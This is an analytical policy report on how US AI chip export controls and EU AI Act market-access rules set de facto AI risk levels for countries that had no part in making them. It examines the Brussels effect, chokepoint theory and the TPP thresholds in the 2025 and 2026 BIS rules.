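# De facto global AI risk levels set through export controls and market access

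## How one country's access rules can set an AI risk level for others

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on things that a few governments control. The best chips for training AI models come from supply chains that rely on American technology, and the United States requires licences for many exports of them. Many of the most capable models, known as frontier models, belong to American companies that are subject to American law. The European Union controls entry to one of the world's largest markets. When one of these governments attaches a condition to something it controls, people elsewhere must meet the condition or go without. The condition can then help determine how much AI risk their own countries face.

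Malaysia's government has no vote on American or European rules, but a Malaysian company needs an American licence to buy advanced AI chips, and a Malaysian developer that wants European customers must follow European law. Malaysia is an example of an excluded state, meaning a state that a rule affects in practice although it had no part in making it.

### What a risk level is

Safety engineers measure risk by how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. Precautions lower the risk but rarely remove it, and engineers call the remainder residual risk. A risk level is the amount of risk a rule still permits when everyone complies with it.

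In some industries, regulators set the acceptable level of risk as a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The Federal Aviation Administration chooses this figure, not the aircraft makers. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

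AI has nothing so exact. Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model triggers extra safeguards. A threshold might be the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such a threshold is only a proxy for risk, because it shows that a harm is possible but often leaves out circumstances such as how many people would attempt it.

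Access conditions imply a risk level even if the government never states one. These conditions are the requirements for obtaining chips, computing power, a model or entry to a market. According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), AI developers define their risk tolerance implicitly, through the safeguards they choose, and most outsiders cannot tell what it is. The same reasoning applies to governments that set access conditions. Suppose a government allows the sale of any model that refuses 99 out of 100 test requests for help with a cyberattack. It has then accepted the harm that may come from the hundredth request, from attacks the testers did not think of, and from everything the test leaves out, such as fraud, even if no official has ever estimated the total.

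Access conditions that do not mention safety also imply a risk level. If a government sells chips to any buyer from a friendly country without asking what the buyer will build, its rule permits whatever risk remains under that buyer's own practices, though other laws may still restrict the buyer. The risk people in a country face depends on all the rules that apply there, and on whether someone can get the same chips or a similar model from a supplier those rules do not cover.

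The right level for one country may also be wrong for another. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford to repair but that might be catastrophic in a poorer one. A rule-maker who weighs only the harm at home can therefore set a level that is too lax for people abroad. The level can also be too strict for them, if they would accept more risk in return for cheaper access to the technology.

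### The three channels

Chip exports are the oldest of these channels. Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur orders several thousand advanced AI chips for a new data centre. The order needs approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on AI chips. BIS added Malaysia and four other countries to its licence requirement in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If BIS refuses the sale, or approves it with conditions on who may use the chips, the American decision shapes what Malaysians can build and who can build it.

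Market access rules work differently from export controls, because nobody has to withhold a product. A developer in Seoul that offers a general-purpose model to customers in Germany must satisfy EU law. Maintaining a separate version for Europe costs money, so the developer may sell the European version everywhere. Users in Nairobi then get a model built to EU requirements, although no Kenyan or Korean law requires it. This is one form of the Brussels effect, a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined for the spread of EU rules abroad.

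The remaining channel is access to cloud computing and to finished models. A company can rent time on chips in another country's data centre and use them over a network, which is known as remote access. A Chinese firm that cannot import certain chips could rent them in a third country, and BIS (2026) gave this possibility as its reason for a rule on remote access. Similarly, most users reach a frontier model through the developer's servers and lose access when the developer switches it off. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two of its models for all customers after the US government ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recounts.

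### How rules measure chips and models

An official who must decide which chips or models need permission wants a number that is easy to check. US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP, for chips. To calculate it, one takes the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

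A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, roughly the speed of Nvidia's widely used H100, has a TPP of 16,000 (1,000 × 16). Many chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but their TPP stays the same (2,000 × 8), so a manufacturer cannot change the score by quoting the 8-bit speed.

TPP can also be added up across chips. Applicants for an export licence must state the total TPP of the AI chips they want to ship, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the licensing rules. The remote-access rule of November 2026 applies to data centres that provide more than 12,000,000 TPP, equivalent to 750 chips like the one above, to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

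For models, the usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training. TPP describes how fast hardware can work, whereas training compute describes how much work someone has done with it. The two connect through time. If 750 such chips run for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed, they perform

750 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

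Under a cut-off of 12,000,000 TPP, a customer can therefore train any model achievable with about that much computation in 100 days, or with more computation over a longer period, without a licence under that particular rule.

Neither is a direct measure of danger. Two models with the same training compute may differ greatly in what they can do and how well their developers have secured them. Researchers also keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a threshold that stays fixed for three years can permit more risk at the end than at the beginning, even if no one decided to allow it.

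### How a national law applies abroad

BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the US export regulations, covers all items in the United States and all US-origin items wherever they are. An American chip therefore remains subject to US law after it is sold abroad. Whether a covered item needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the purpose. If a chip's foreign owner sends it from Singapore to Vietnam, that is a re-export and may require a US licence. Giving it to a different user within Singapore, or changing its use there, is an in-country transfer and may also require one.

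Many AI chips come from factories outside the United States, and for these BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule. The version for advanced computing asks about the chip's production and its type:

- Did the manufacturer make it directly with certain US technology or software, or in a plant where essential equipment is itself a product of such technology?
- Is it among the advanced chips and computers on the US control list?

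If both answers are yes, US law covers the chip when someone knows it is going anywhere in the world. A chip made in a Taiwanese factory with American production technology can therefore need a US licence to be shipped to Malaysia, even if it never enters the United States. Under a separate test, US law generally covers foreign goods with American parts if controlled US content exceeds 25 percent of their value, or 10 percent for a few heavily restricted destinations. For some goods, any amount is enough.

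An export can also take place inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a colleague who is a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country, called a deemed export. BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected persons. The definition leaves out object code, the form in which software runs on a machine. It clearly covers an engineer who reads a blueprint, but less clearly a customer who types questions to a model and never sees its code. Even so, Greenberg Traurig warned companies after the June 2026 order that their foreign employees' use of a controlled model could count as a deemed export.

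Under BIS's rules, complying with a foreign law does not excuse anyone from complying with the American one, and the reverse is also true. One large gap is that the rules mostly don't cover technology and software published without restrictions, so licence requirements generally don't apply to a model that its developer has put on the internet for anyone to download.

Under *Article 2*, the EU AI Act applies to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also applies to foreign providers and users of AI systems when the output is used in the EU. A firm in India that runs software to rank job applicants for a French employer can fall under the Act even if the software never leaves India. The Act does not cover the same firm's work for an Indian employer, and it exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security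 purposes. Where EU requirements have spread further, companies or other governments have chosen to follow them.

### Who may have powerful AI, and how safe it must be

People use the phrase "AI risk standard" for two kinds of rule. One kind limits who may obtain powerful AI. For example, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the US government never enforced, would have sorted the world into tiers for access to AI chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule was meant to regulate the global spread of the most advanced models and of large chip clusters, to protect US national security and foreign policy interests. The other kind sets how safe a model must be, whoever uses it. For example, the EU requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

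Export approval and model safety do not always go together. An approved buyer can use licensed chips to train a model carelessly, while a buyer rejected by BIS may be more careful. A model can pass every safety test in Europe and still go to a customer the US government would never approve. Keeping powerful AI away from a hostile army may well make other countries safer, but it does not give them a better-tested model.

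Governments sometimes respond to concerns about a model's safety by restricting who can use it. By Anthropic's account, the June 2026 order arose from a possible way around the safeguards on one of its models, but the order restricted access by nationality.

### Unilateral and negotiated, de jure and de facto

A rule is negotiated when the states it affects have agreed on it, and unilateral when one government or bloc decides alone. The AI Act was negotiated within the EU, where governments and the European Parliament bargained over the draft for more than two years, as the introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* describes. But it is unilateral for a developer in Seoul, who had no representative in those talks.

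A rule applies de jure when the law requires people to follow it, and de facto when they follow it without a legal duty. The legal scholar Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, uses this distinction to separate four things that writers group together as the Brussels effect. Three are de jure: EU law may apply directly to companies abroad, foreign legislatures may copy it, and its standards may enter international agreements, which other countries then write into their own law. The fourth, in which companies adopt EU rules for their worldwide business because it suits them, is de facto, and is the one Bradford mainly had in mind.

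A rule can be de jure under one country's law and de facto in another country. An American re-export rule binds a Malaysian reseller under US law, but Malaysia's parliament has enacted no such rule, so in Malaysia it is de facto. A de facto global risk level would hold in practice across most of the world even though no worldwide law sets it.

A country can have the power to set such a level without legitimacy, the right to make rules for others. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* holds that regulators should in principle set society's tolerance for AI risk through democratically legitimate processes, which is straightforward when the people at risk are also the voters. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argued that any decision about whether a risk is acceptable should consider the views of everyone who may be exposed to it. A 1980 report for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator,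 concluded that even the choice of a method for judging acceptable risk is political, because each method favours particular interests and carries a message about "who should rule and what should matter".

American and European access rules therefore raise two questions. Do they set the level of AI risk for countries that had no say in them, or do smuggling, rival suppliers and separate product versions for different markets prevent that? And where the rules do set the level, what gives the United States or the European Union the right to choose it?

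## Why foreign companies and governments comply: the theory

A developer in Seoul that sells in Germany has to obey EU law there, but nothing obliges it to give users in Nairobi the same model. Malaysia's government could tell its companies to buy chips elsewhere instead of accepting American conditions. Each weighs the burden of complying against what it would lose by refusing. Anu Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect explains their choices by the value of access to a large market. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman look instead at suppliers and intermediaries that are hard to avoid.

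### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that EU rules spread abroad without help from international institutions or the cooperation of other nations. In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said that market forces alone are enough to spread them, because few global companies can afford to give up European customers. Foreign governments may adopt similar rules, either because companies that already comply lobby for them at home or because EU law gives a small ministry a detailed text to adapt.

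Five conditions must all hold:

- The market is large and fairly uniform.
- The regulator has the expertise and powers to write rules and enforce them.
- It has the political will to make them strict.
- The rules aim at something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they live, whereas capital can leave.
- Companies find it too difficult or expensive to split their products by region, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

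Europe's market is probably large enough to matter to frontier developers, though the available figures are old. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) puts the EU's share of the world AI market at 15 percent or more. This is a rough estimate based on spending data, which suggested about 20 percent, and on Europe's share of the software market (22 percent) and of world GDP (15 percent). A large market gives a company a reason to stay, but most of its customers are still outside Europe, and if it followed EU rules worldwide, it would have to pay any running costs of compliance for them too. For the rules to spread, the company must also sell across borders, as frontier developers seem to. EU chemicals rules spread through global manufacturers, but EU metals rules did not spread because metal companies mostly sold within their own region.

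Regulatory capacity is harder to judge. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of annual turnover, but it must first find the violations. Its record of enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is mixed. Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, but the Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported that year that 98 percent of the major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several American technology companies. A 2024 study by Czerniawski, summarised in AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026), found that enforcing the GDPR outside the EU has been persistently difficult. This difficulty matters less for a frontier developer with large European sales, because the EU can threaten those sales.

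EU rules can change anything abroad only if they are stricter than other countries' rules on at least one point. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to be stricter than the United States, but the EU has since become less willing to be strict. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed pausing the AI Act's implementation. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* attributes this to the need for innovation and a "Washington Pull" towards more permissive rules. According to ECFR's *Thrown under the omnibus*, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then tied relief from 50 percent tariffs on European steel and aluminium to weaker EU laws on digital markets and services. By June 2026 the resulting package had weakened the Act before it fully applied, according to PISM's *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*. Europe may therefore meet Bradford's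 third condition only while other powers do not make strict rules too expensive.

European users will not move abroad to get better AI, but developers and business customers can more easily take their business elsewhere. A manufacturer could build its next automated factory outside the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung warned that a developer could launch its model elsewhere first and comply with EU law later. In the meantime, users in other countries would have a model that may not yet comply with it.

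Bradford considers non-divisibility the most important part of the theory. Sometimes the law prevents a company from treating markets separately: two global companies cannot complete a merger in one country while another blocks it. In other cases, splitting the product is technically hard or would lose the savings from producing one version at scale. For AI, Siegmann and Anderljung ask how early in development the European version must diverge from the other one, and they call an early split "early forking". A rule about training data might force a company to train a second model, whereas a company can meet a rule that chatbots must identify themselves by adding a line of text for users with European internet addresses. Tesla made a similarly cheap change when it used a software update to reduce Autopilot's functions in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

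Frontier models are only partly divisible by market. If safety tests for the EU reveal a flaw in the underlying model, the developer has little reason to fix it only for European users. But a filter that blocks dangerous answers is a separate layer, so the company could use it in the EU and not elsewhere.

### One global version or two

Siegmann and Anderljung turn the theory into two decisions. The company decides whether to stay in the EU, and if it stays, whether to sell the EU version elsewhere. In simplified form, it sells one version worldwide if

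cost of a separate version > cost of extending compliance + sales lost outside the EU.

A company that makes a separate version for markets outside the EU must pay to develop and maintain it, distinguish European customers from others, and document it for other regulators. Selling the EU version everywhere may require more staff to monitor the system. Sales fall if customers outside the EU dislike that version, but they may rise if customers take EU compliance as a sign of quality, as buyers in Australia and New Zealand do with the EU's CE safety mark.

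The company leaves if complying costs more than it earns in the European market. Strictly speaking, it must also count the cost of whichever option it chooses for the rest of the world. The table shows four cases with invented figures, in millions of euros a year.

| Case | EU profit before compliance | EU compliance | Separate version | Extending compliance, plus lost sales | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
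| Starting point | 600 | 150 | 80 | 30 + 20 = 50 | One global version |
| A better rival appears outside the EU | 600 | 150 | 80 | 30 + 70 = 100 | Two versions |
| A regional filter satisfies the law | 600 | 150 | 10 | 30 + 20 = 50 | Two versions |
| A better rival takes EU customers | 180 | 150 | 80 | 30 + 20 = 50 | The company leaves |

In the second case, EU law has not changed, but the company stops selling its EU version in Nairobi because too many customers there would switch to a less restricted rival. In the last case, the company still earns 180 million in Europe and spends 150 million on compliance there, but the remaining 30 million does not cover the 50 million that a common version costs it elsewhere.

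The calculation assumes that a product legal in the EU is legal everywhere. If another country's rules conflict with the EU's, the company needs two versions, whatever they cost. Many global companies already make separate products for China, which is one reason Siegmann and Anderljung thought a similar "Beijing effect" was unlikely.

### The 2022 forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung were forecasting the effects of a draft, the Commission's 2021 proposal, which concentrated on "high-risk" systems, those for sensitive uses such as medical devices, hiring and border control. The Commission expected these to make up only 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market. It estimated that meeting the rules and proving compliance would add 6 to 10 percent to the cost of developing such a system, while a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17 percent.

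Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies would probably extend the rules on medical devices worldwide, since manufacturers already tend to make one product for all markets and would not want to repeat expensive clinical studies. They expected the rules to spread little in credit scoring, where companies work under different national rules, or in policing and other government uses. They thought bans would mostly keep products out of Europe without changing them elsewhere. They considered requirements for documentation, robustness and cybersecurity more likely to spread, because companies need to do much of the work only once.

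They were less sure about general-purpose models, but thought some would probably show a Brussels effect, depending on whether the final law covered them, how large the market for high-risk uses became, and whether compliance required changes to training. EU legislators settled the first point when they added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT. The forecast's cost estimates are for systems such as hiring software, so they are a poor guide to what a frontier developer now spends.

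### Hubs and chokepoints

The United States has power over chips that does not depend on how many customers it has. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains this kind of power through the shape of economic networks. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, since these offer the most partners and often the lowest costs. As a result, a few nodes become hubs that nearly everyone uses, without anyone planning it.

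Their main example from finance is SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium that carries payment instructions between banks. Banks founded it in 1973 to replace slow and insecure telegrams. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank without access would have found it very difficult to make international payments.

A government with authority over a hub can collect information about what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, it needs physical or legal control of the hub and domestic institutions able to use that control. The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could make American companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for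 demanding that they cut off whole countries.

Farrell and Newman distinguish this power from the power of a large market, which is Bradford's subject, and from a country's dependence on one trading partner. They studied finance and the internet and mention supply chains only briefly, so applying their theory to AI chips extends it. The theory fits fairly well, because chip production runs through a small number of companies that rely on American technology, and BIS can refuse a sale through its licensing system. BIS also learns from licence applications who wants chips and how many, which is a modest panopticon effect.

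The theory fits finished AI models less well, because a customer who loses one model can often switch to another. Farrell and Newman say their theory is unlikely to apply to commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared network. The power a government gains by controlling a frontier model therefore depends on how far that model is ahead of the best model outside the government's control.

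### When a government accepts a supplier's conditions

Farrell and Newman do not put their argument as an inequality, but a simple one captures the choice of a government that wants chips. It accepts the supplier's conditions while

value of access − cost of the conditions > value of the best alternative.

A country that rejects the conditions on American chips might use another country's chips, use smuggled ones, or do without. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American chips are worth $10 billion to a country over five years, and that the conditions, such as inspections and limits on who may rent the chips, cost it $3 billion. Weaker chips from another supplier would be worth $5 billion. The government accepts the conditions because the American chips are still worth $7 billion after those costs, which is more than the other supplier's chips are worth.

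Suppose the other supplier's chips improve and are now worth $8 billion to the government. They are still worse than the American chips, but the government refuses the American offer, which is worth only $7 billion with its conditions attached. In general, a buyer will choose a worse substitute if it is worth more than the better product with its conditions.

The same numbers can be used to calculate how much a supplier can demand. At first, the United States could impose conditions costing the country up to $5 billion (10 − 5) before it walked away. Afterwards, the limit is $2 billion (10 − 8), so the United States must relax its conditions to keep the customer. If those conditions were limiting AI risk, competition between suppliers has raised the permitted risk. It is an empirical question how good Chinese chips are and how easily buyers can smuggle American ones.

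Some conditions place little burden on the buyer. A government may want secure data centres anyway, and a requirement to protect them from theft could even benefit it. Other conditions create political problems as well as expense, for example if voters resent foreign inspectors.

Dependence also gives companies and governments a reason to build alternatives. Banks created SWIFT partly because they feared relying on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. Farrell and Newman expect established hubs to withstand such efforts in the short to medium term but accept that networks may change over a longer period. Buyers might therefore comply with a supplier's conditions for years, then stop once they have alternatives.

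### Experimentalist governance

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, doubts that the AI Act will spread as the GDPR did. He draws on "experimentalist governance", Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory about governments that face the same problem without knowing which policies work. No central body sets the rules, so each government tries its own approach, watches the results elsewhere and copies what seems useful. Their policies may converge, or stay different where circumstances differ. Crum places this theory and the Brussels effect on one spectrum, with the Brussels effect at the extreme where everyone recognises the EU as the world's rule-setter.

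Part of Crum's case is that the GDPR could build on long experience with privacy law, whereas the harms from AI are much less certain. Crum also argues that AI companies may want regulation because customers need some reason to trust their products, so other governments have grounds to regulate without pressure from Brussels. Finally, Crum expects the AI market to be more fragmented than the market for internet platforms, since users can switch models and companies can adapt applications to each country.

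This last argument is stronger for applications than for frontier models. A carmaker can easily install different software in different countries, but a developer that has to change how it trains a frontier model would pay much more to make a second version. Being able to switch easily between models also does not make it easy to produce regional versions of any one model.

Crum also argues that the AI Act is hard for others to copy because it is unfinished, and that it will itself be shaped by lessons from abroad. The Act mostly prescribes procedures and leaves the detailed standards for later. Providers of many high-risk systems assess their own compliance, while companies, academics and civil society groups help draft codes of practice for general-purpose models. A company could still apply these procedures worldwide. But if two companies follow the same procedure and accept different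 dangers, the EU has spread a way of managing risk but not a particular risk level.

Some policy researchers want the EU to choose cooperation deliberately. ECDPM's *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'* recommends that the EU develop open protocols and standards with partners such as India, Brazil and Japan.

### Predictions that distinguish the theories

A company that makes its models safer worldwide after an EU law takes effect may be avoiding the cost of a second version, as Bradford would expect. It may also be responding to customers and governments elsewhere that want the same thing, which is closer to Crum's view. Researchers can help distinguish these explanations by looking at which requirements spread. If costs drive the decision, changes to training and testing should appear worldwide, while labels and regional filters should often stay in Europe. Companies should also drop some practices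 abroad when the EU relaxes the rule behind them, if dropping them saves money. If governments and companies are mainly learning from each other, practices that work should survive even after the EU stops requiring them.

New laws are another way to test the two views. Bradford's theory implies that foreign legislatures will borrow heavily from EU law, sometimes after lobbying by companies that already comply with it. Crum's view implies that they will combine provisions from several countries with their own, and that the EU will revise its rules in light of what happens elsewhere.

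Market power and control of a hub should also change for different reasons. A good Chinese chip would weaken US control over a Malaysian data centre, but a Malaysian developer selling in Germany would still have to follow EU law. If Europe's share of the world AI market halved, companies would have less reason to build their global products around EU rules, but BIS's power over chips would stay much the same.

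## What the US chip export rules say

The United States has changed its conditions on AI chip exports several times since January 2025. It planned to ration chips to most of the world, abandoned the plan, and opened a route for some sales to China. In November 2026 it added licence requirements for five countries and for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The content of these conditions affects how much AI risk remains, and buyers with better alternatives are less likely to accept them.

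### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. Companies would have needed permission to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions that depended mainly on the buyer's country. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) compares the scheme to the Allied powers' rationing in the First World War.

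Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, faced no quota. The policy for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, was to refuse applications. Most other countries would have received a quota, including some close American partners such as Poland, which belongs to both NATO and the EU.

The standard quota was 790,000,000 TPP per country for 2025 to 2027. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 TPP, so the quota equalled about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its quota by signing an arrangement with the United States to align its export controls and technology security with American policy. Small orders did not count towards the quota. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) capped these orders at 26,900,000 TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s.

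Large data-centre operators could apply for an approved status that let them import chips without a separate licence for each shipment. With this status, an operator from one of the 18 countries could build in many places, but could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the favoured group. It also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new one. Operators based in quota countries could apply for a similar status that gave them a larger allowance than the ordinary quota.

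Approved operators had to secure their networks to the standard that the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data, protect their buildings, vet staff and report to BIS. Some conditions applied to favoured countries too. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, BIS had to receive a certification before the first export if a shipment exceeded 253,000,000 TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

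The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. The control applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, but not to open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, though many transfers to companies from favoured countries would have been exempt. The control extended to closed models that foreign developers trained on American chips.

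The 10<sup>26</sup> threshold was due to rise as open models improved. If a developer published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, weaker closed models would no longer need a licence, because foreign buyers could download the stronger open model anyway. This is sensible if the aim is to preserve an American lead. It is less reassuring as a limit on risk, because the permitted level would depend on the most powerful open-weight model released, whether or not anyone had judged that release safe.

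Even the standard quota was large enough to train a model in the controlled range. If a country had installed all 790,000,000 TPP of chips in one data centre and run them for 90 days at 40 percent of top speed, they would have performed about 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The quotas would have slowed most countries and kept the biggest clusters in the United States and the 18 favoured countries, but they would not have prevented frontier-scale training elsewhere.

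The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, just before most of its requirements were due to apply. Morrison Foerster reports that the industry and US allies were protesting against it at the time. A month earlier, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, had filed a complaint that officials wrote the rule without formally consulting the industry and relied on inaccurate data (SIA, 2025). It also rejected the government's assurance that the rule would affect only "the starkest risks" at the frontier. Its members had sales to lose, but most foreign governments could have made the same complaint about consultation. BIS itself said that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

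BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026. For the 18 months before that, companies had to work out which parts of the unenforced rule still reflected BIS's views.

### Licences for sales to China

In January 2026 BIS set out conditions under which it would consider applications to sell certain advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. The Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, lists several of them:

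- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers rigorously, so that no unauthorised party can use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The laboratory confirms the chips' technical characteristics and does not assess the models that the buyer will train. The volume cap protects American customers' supply and limits China's relative position, but it does not measure danger, because it rises with shipments to American customers. If a manufacturer ships 200,000 of a chip to American customers, it may ship up to 100,000 to China, and if the American shipments double, so does the Chinese limit.

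Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever the company is. BIS confirmed this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May. An exporter would therefore need a licence to sell the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, but the subsidiary could still rent them from someone else.

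### The rule of November 2026

Renting chips through the cloud had been legal because of how BIS defined an export. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer in Beijing could use chips in Malaysia and receive the results without any chip crossing a border.

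BIS closed much of this gap with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment period. The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. A Malaysian data-centre company can object, but it has to comply while BIS considers its objections.

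The rule's authorship was also unusual. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as the reason. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, which include China and the Gulf states.

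American companies are exempt from the five-country requirement. If the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, the seller needs no licence as long as it meets reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly. Two neighbouring data centres in Malaysia, one American-owned and one Malaysian-owned, could have the same chips, locks and customers, yet only sales to the Malaysian-owned one would need a licence. BIS may reasonably think it can supervise an American parent more easily, but ownership is at best a rough guide to how likely the chips are to go missing.

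**Data centres that serve Chinese companies.** A second licence requirement applies worldwide to chips for any data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. This group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea, though China's technology companies are the obvious target.

BIS regulates the export of chips according to what the data centre will do with them, but it still does not treat the sale of computing time as an export. Suppose a German data-centre operator in Frankfurt orders chips and plans to rent 20,000,000 TPP of computing power to a Chinese company. The exporter needs a licence if it knows of the plan, and in US export law "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely. The exporter therefore has to investigate its customer, and the operator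 has to find out who owns the companies that rent from it.

The Frankfurt operator cannot avoid the rule by signing the Chinese customer later. If it starts providing that much computing power after the chips arrive, the change of use requires a licence, even if the current owner was not involved in the original purchase. The operator also cannot rely on the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content. Morrison Foerster explains that the control still applies to the chips after someone builds them into a foreign-made machine.

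Data centres that were serving such customers above the threshold before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about whether these earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged.

BIS will decide applications case by case, so a licence requirement is not a ban. BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. This is one of the few places where the rule distinguishes between uses of AI by how dangerous they are.

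The rule leaves a gap because chips that stay in the United States are not exported. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the country and use them from abroad.

A country that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips might design its own and have a factory in Taiwan make them. US rules already require the factory to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless evidence shows otherwise. The new rule gives designers in countries that face a licence requirement fewer ways to overcome that presumption, which makes it harder for those countries to replace American chips with their own designs.

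BIS will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It says they could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It may also temporarily prohibit exports to the foreign companies and individuals involved, or put them on the Entity List, a US list of parties that need a licence to receive American goods.

The import restrictions could hurt exporters that have nothing to do with AI. A Thai government willing to let its data centres serve Chinese customers now has to consider the risk to Thailand's sales of other goods in the United States. The threat lowers the value of refusing American conditions without making American chips any more useful.

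### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. In 90 days of continuous use at 40 percent of top speed, a typical figure for a well-run training project, these chips would perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations on 16-bit numbers.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The 90-day figure is 23 percent of the EU threshold and just over 2 percent of the AI Diffusion Rule's.

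Many developers now do much of their training with 8-bit numbers. This doubles an H100's speed without changing its TPP, so the customer gets twice as much computation without needing a licence. With utilisation unchanged, the results are:

| Number format | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 386 days | 10.6 years |
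| 8-bit | 4.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 193 days | 5.3 years |

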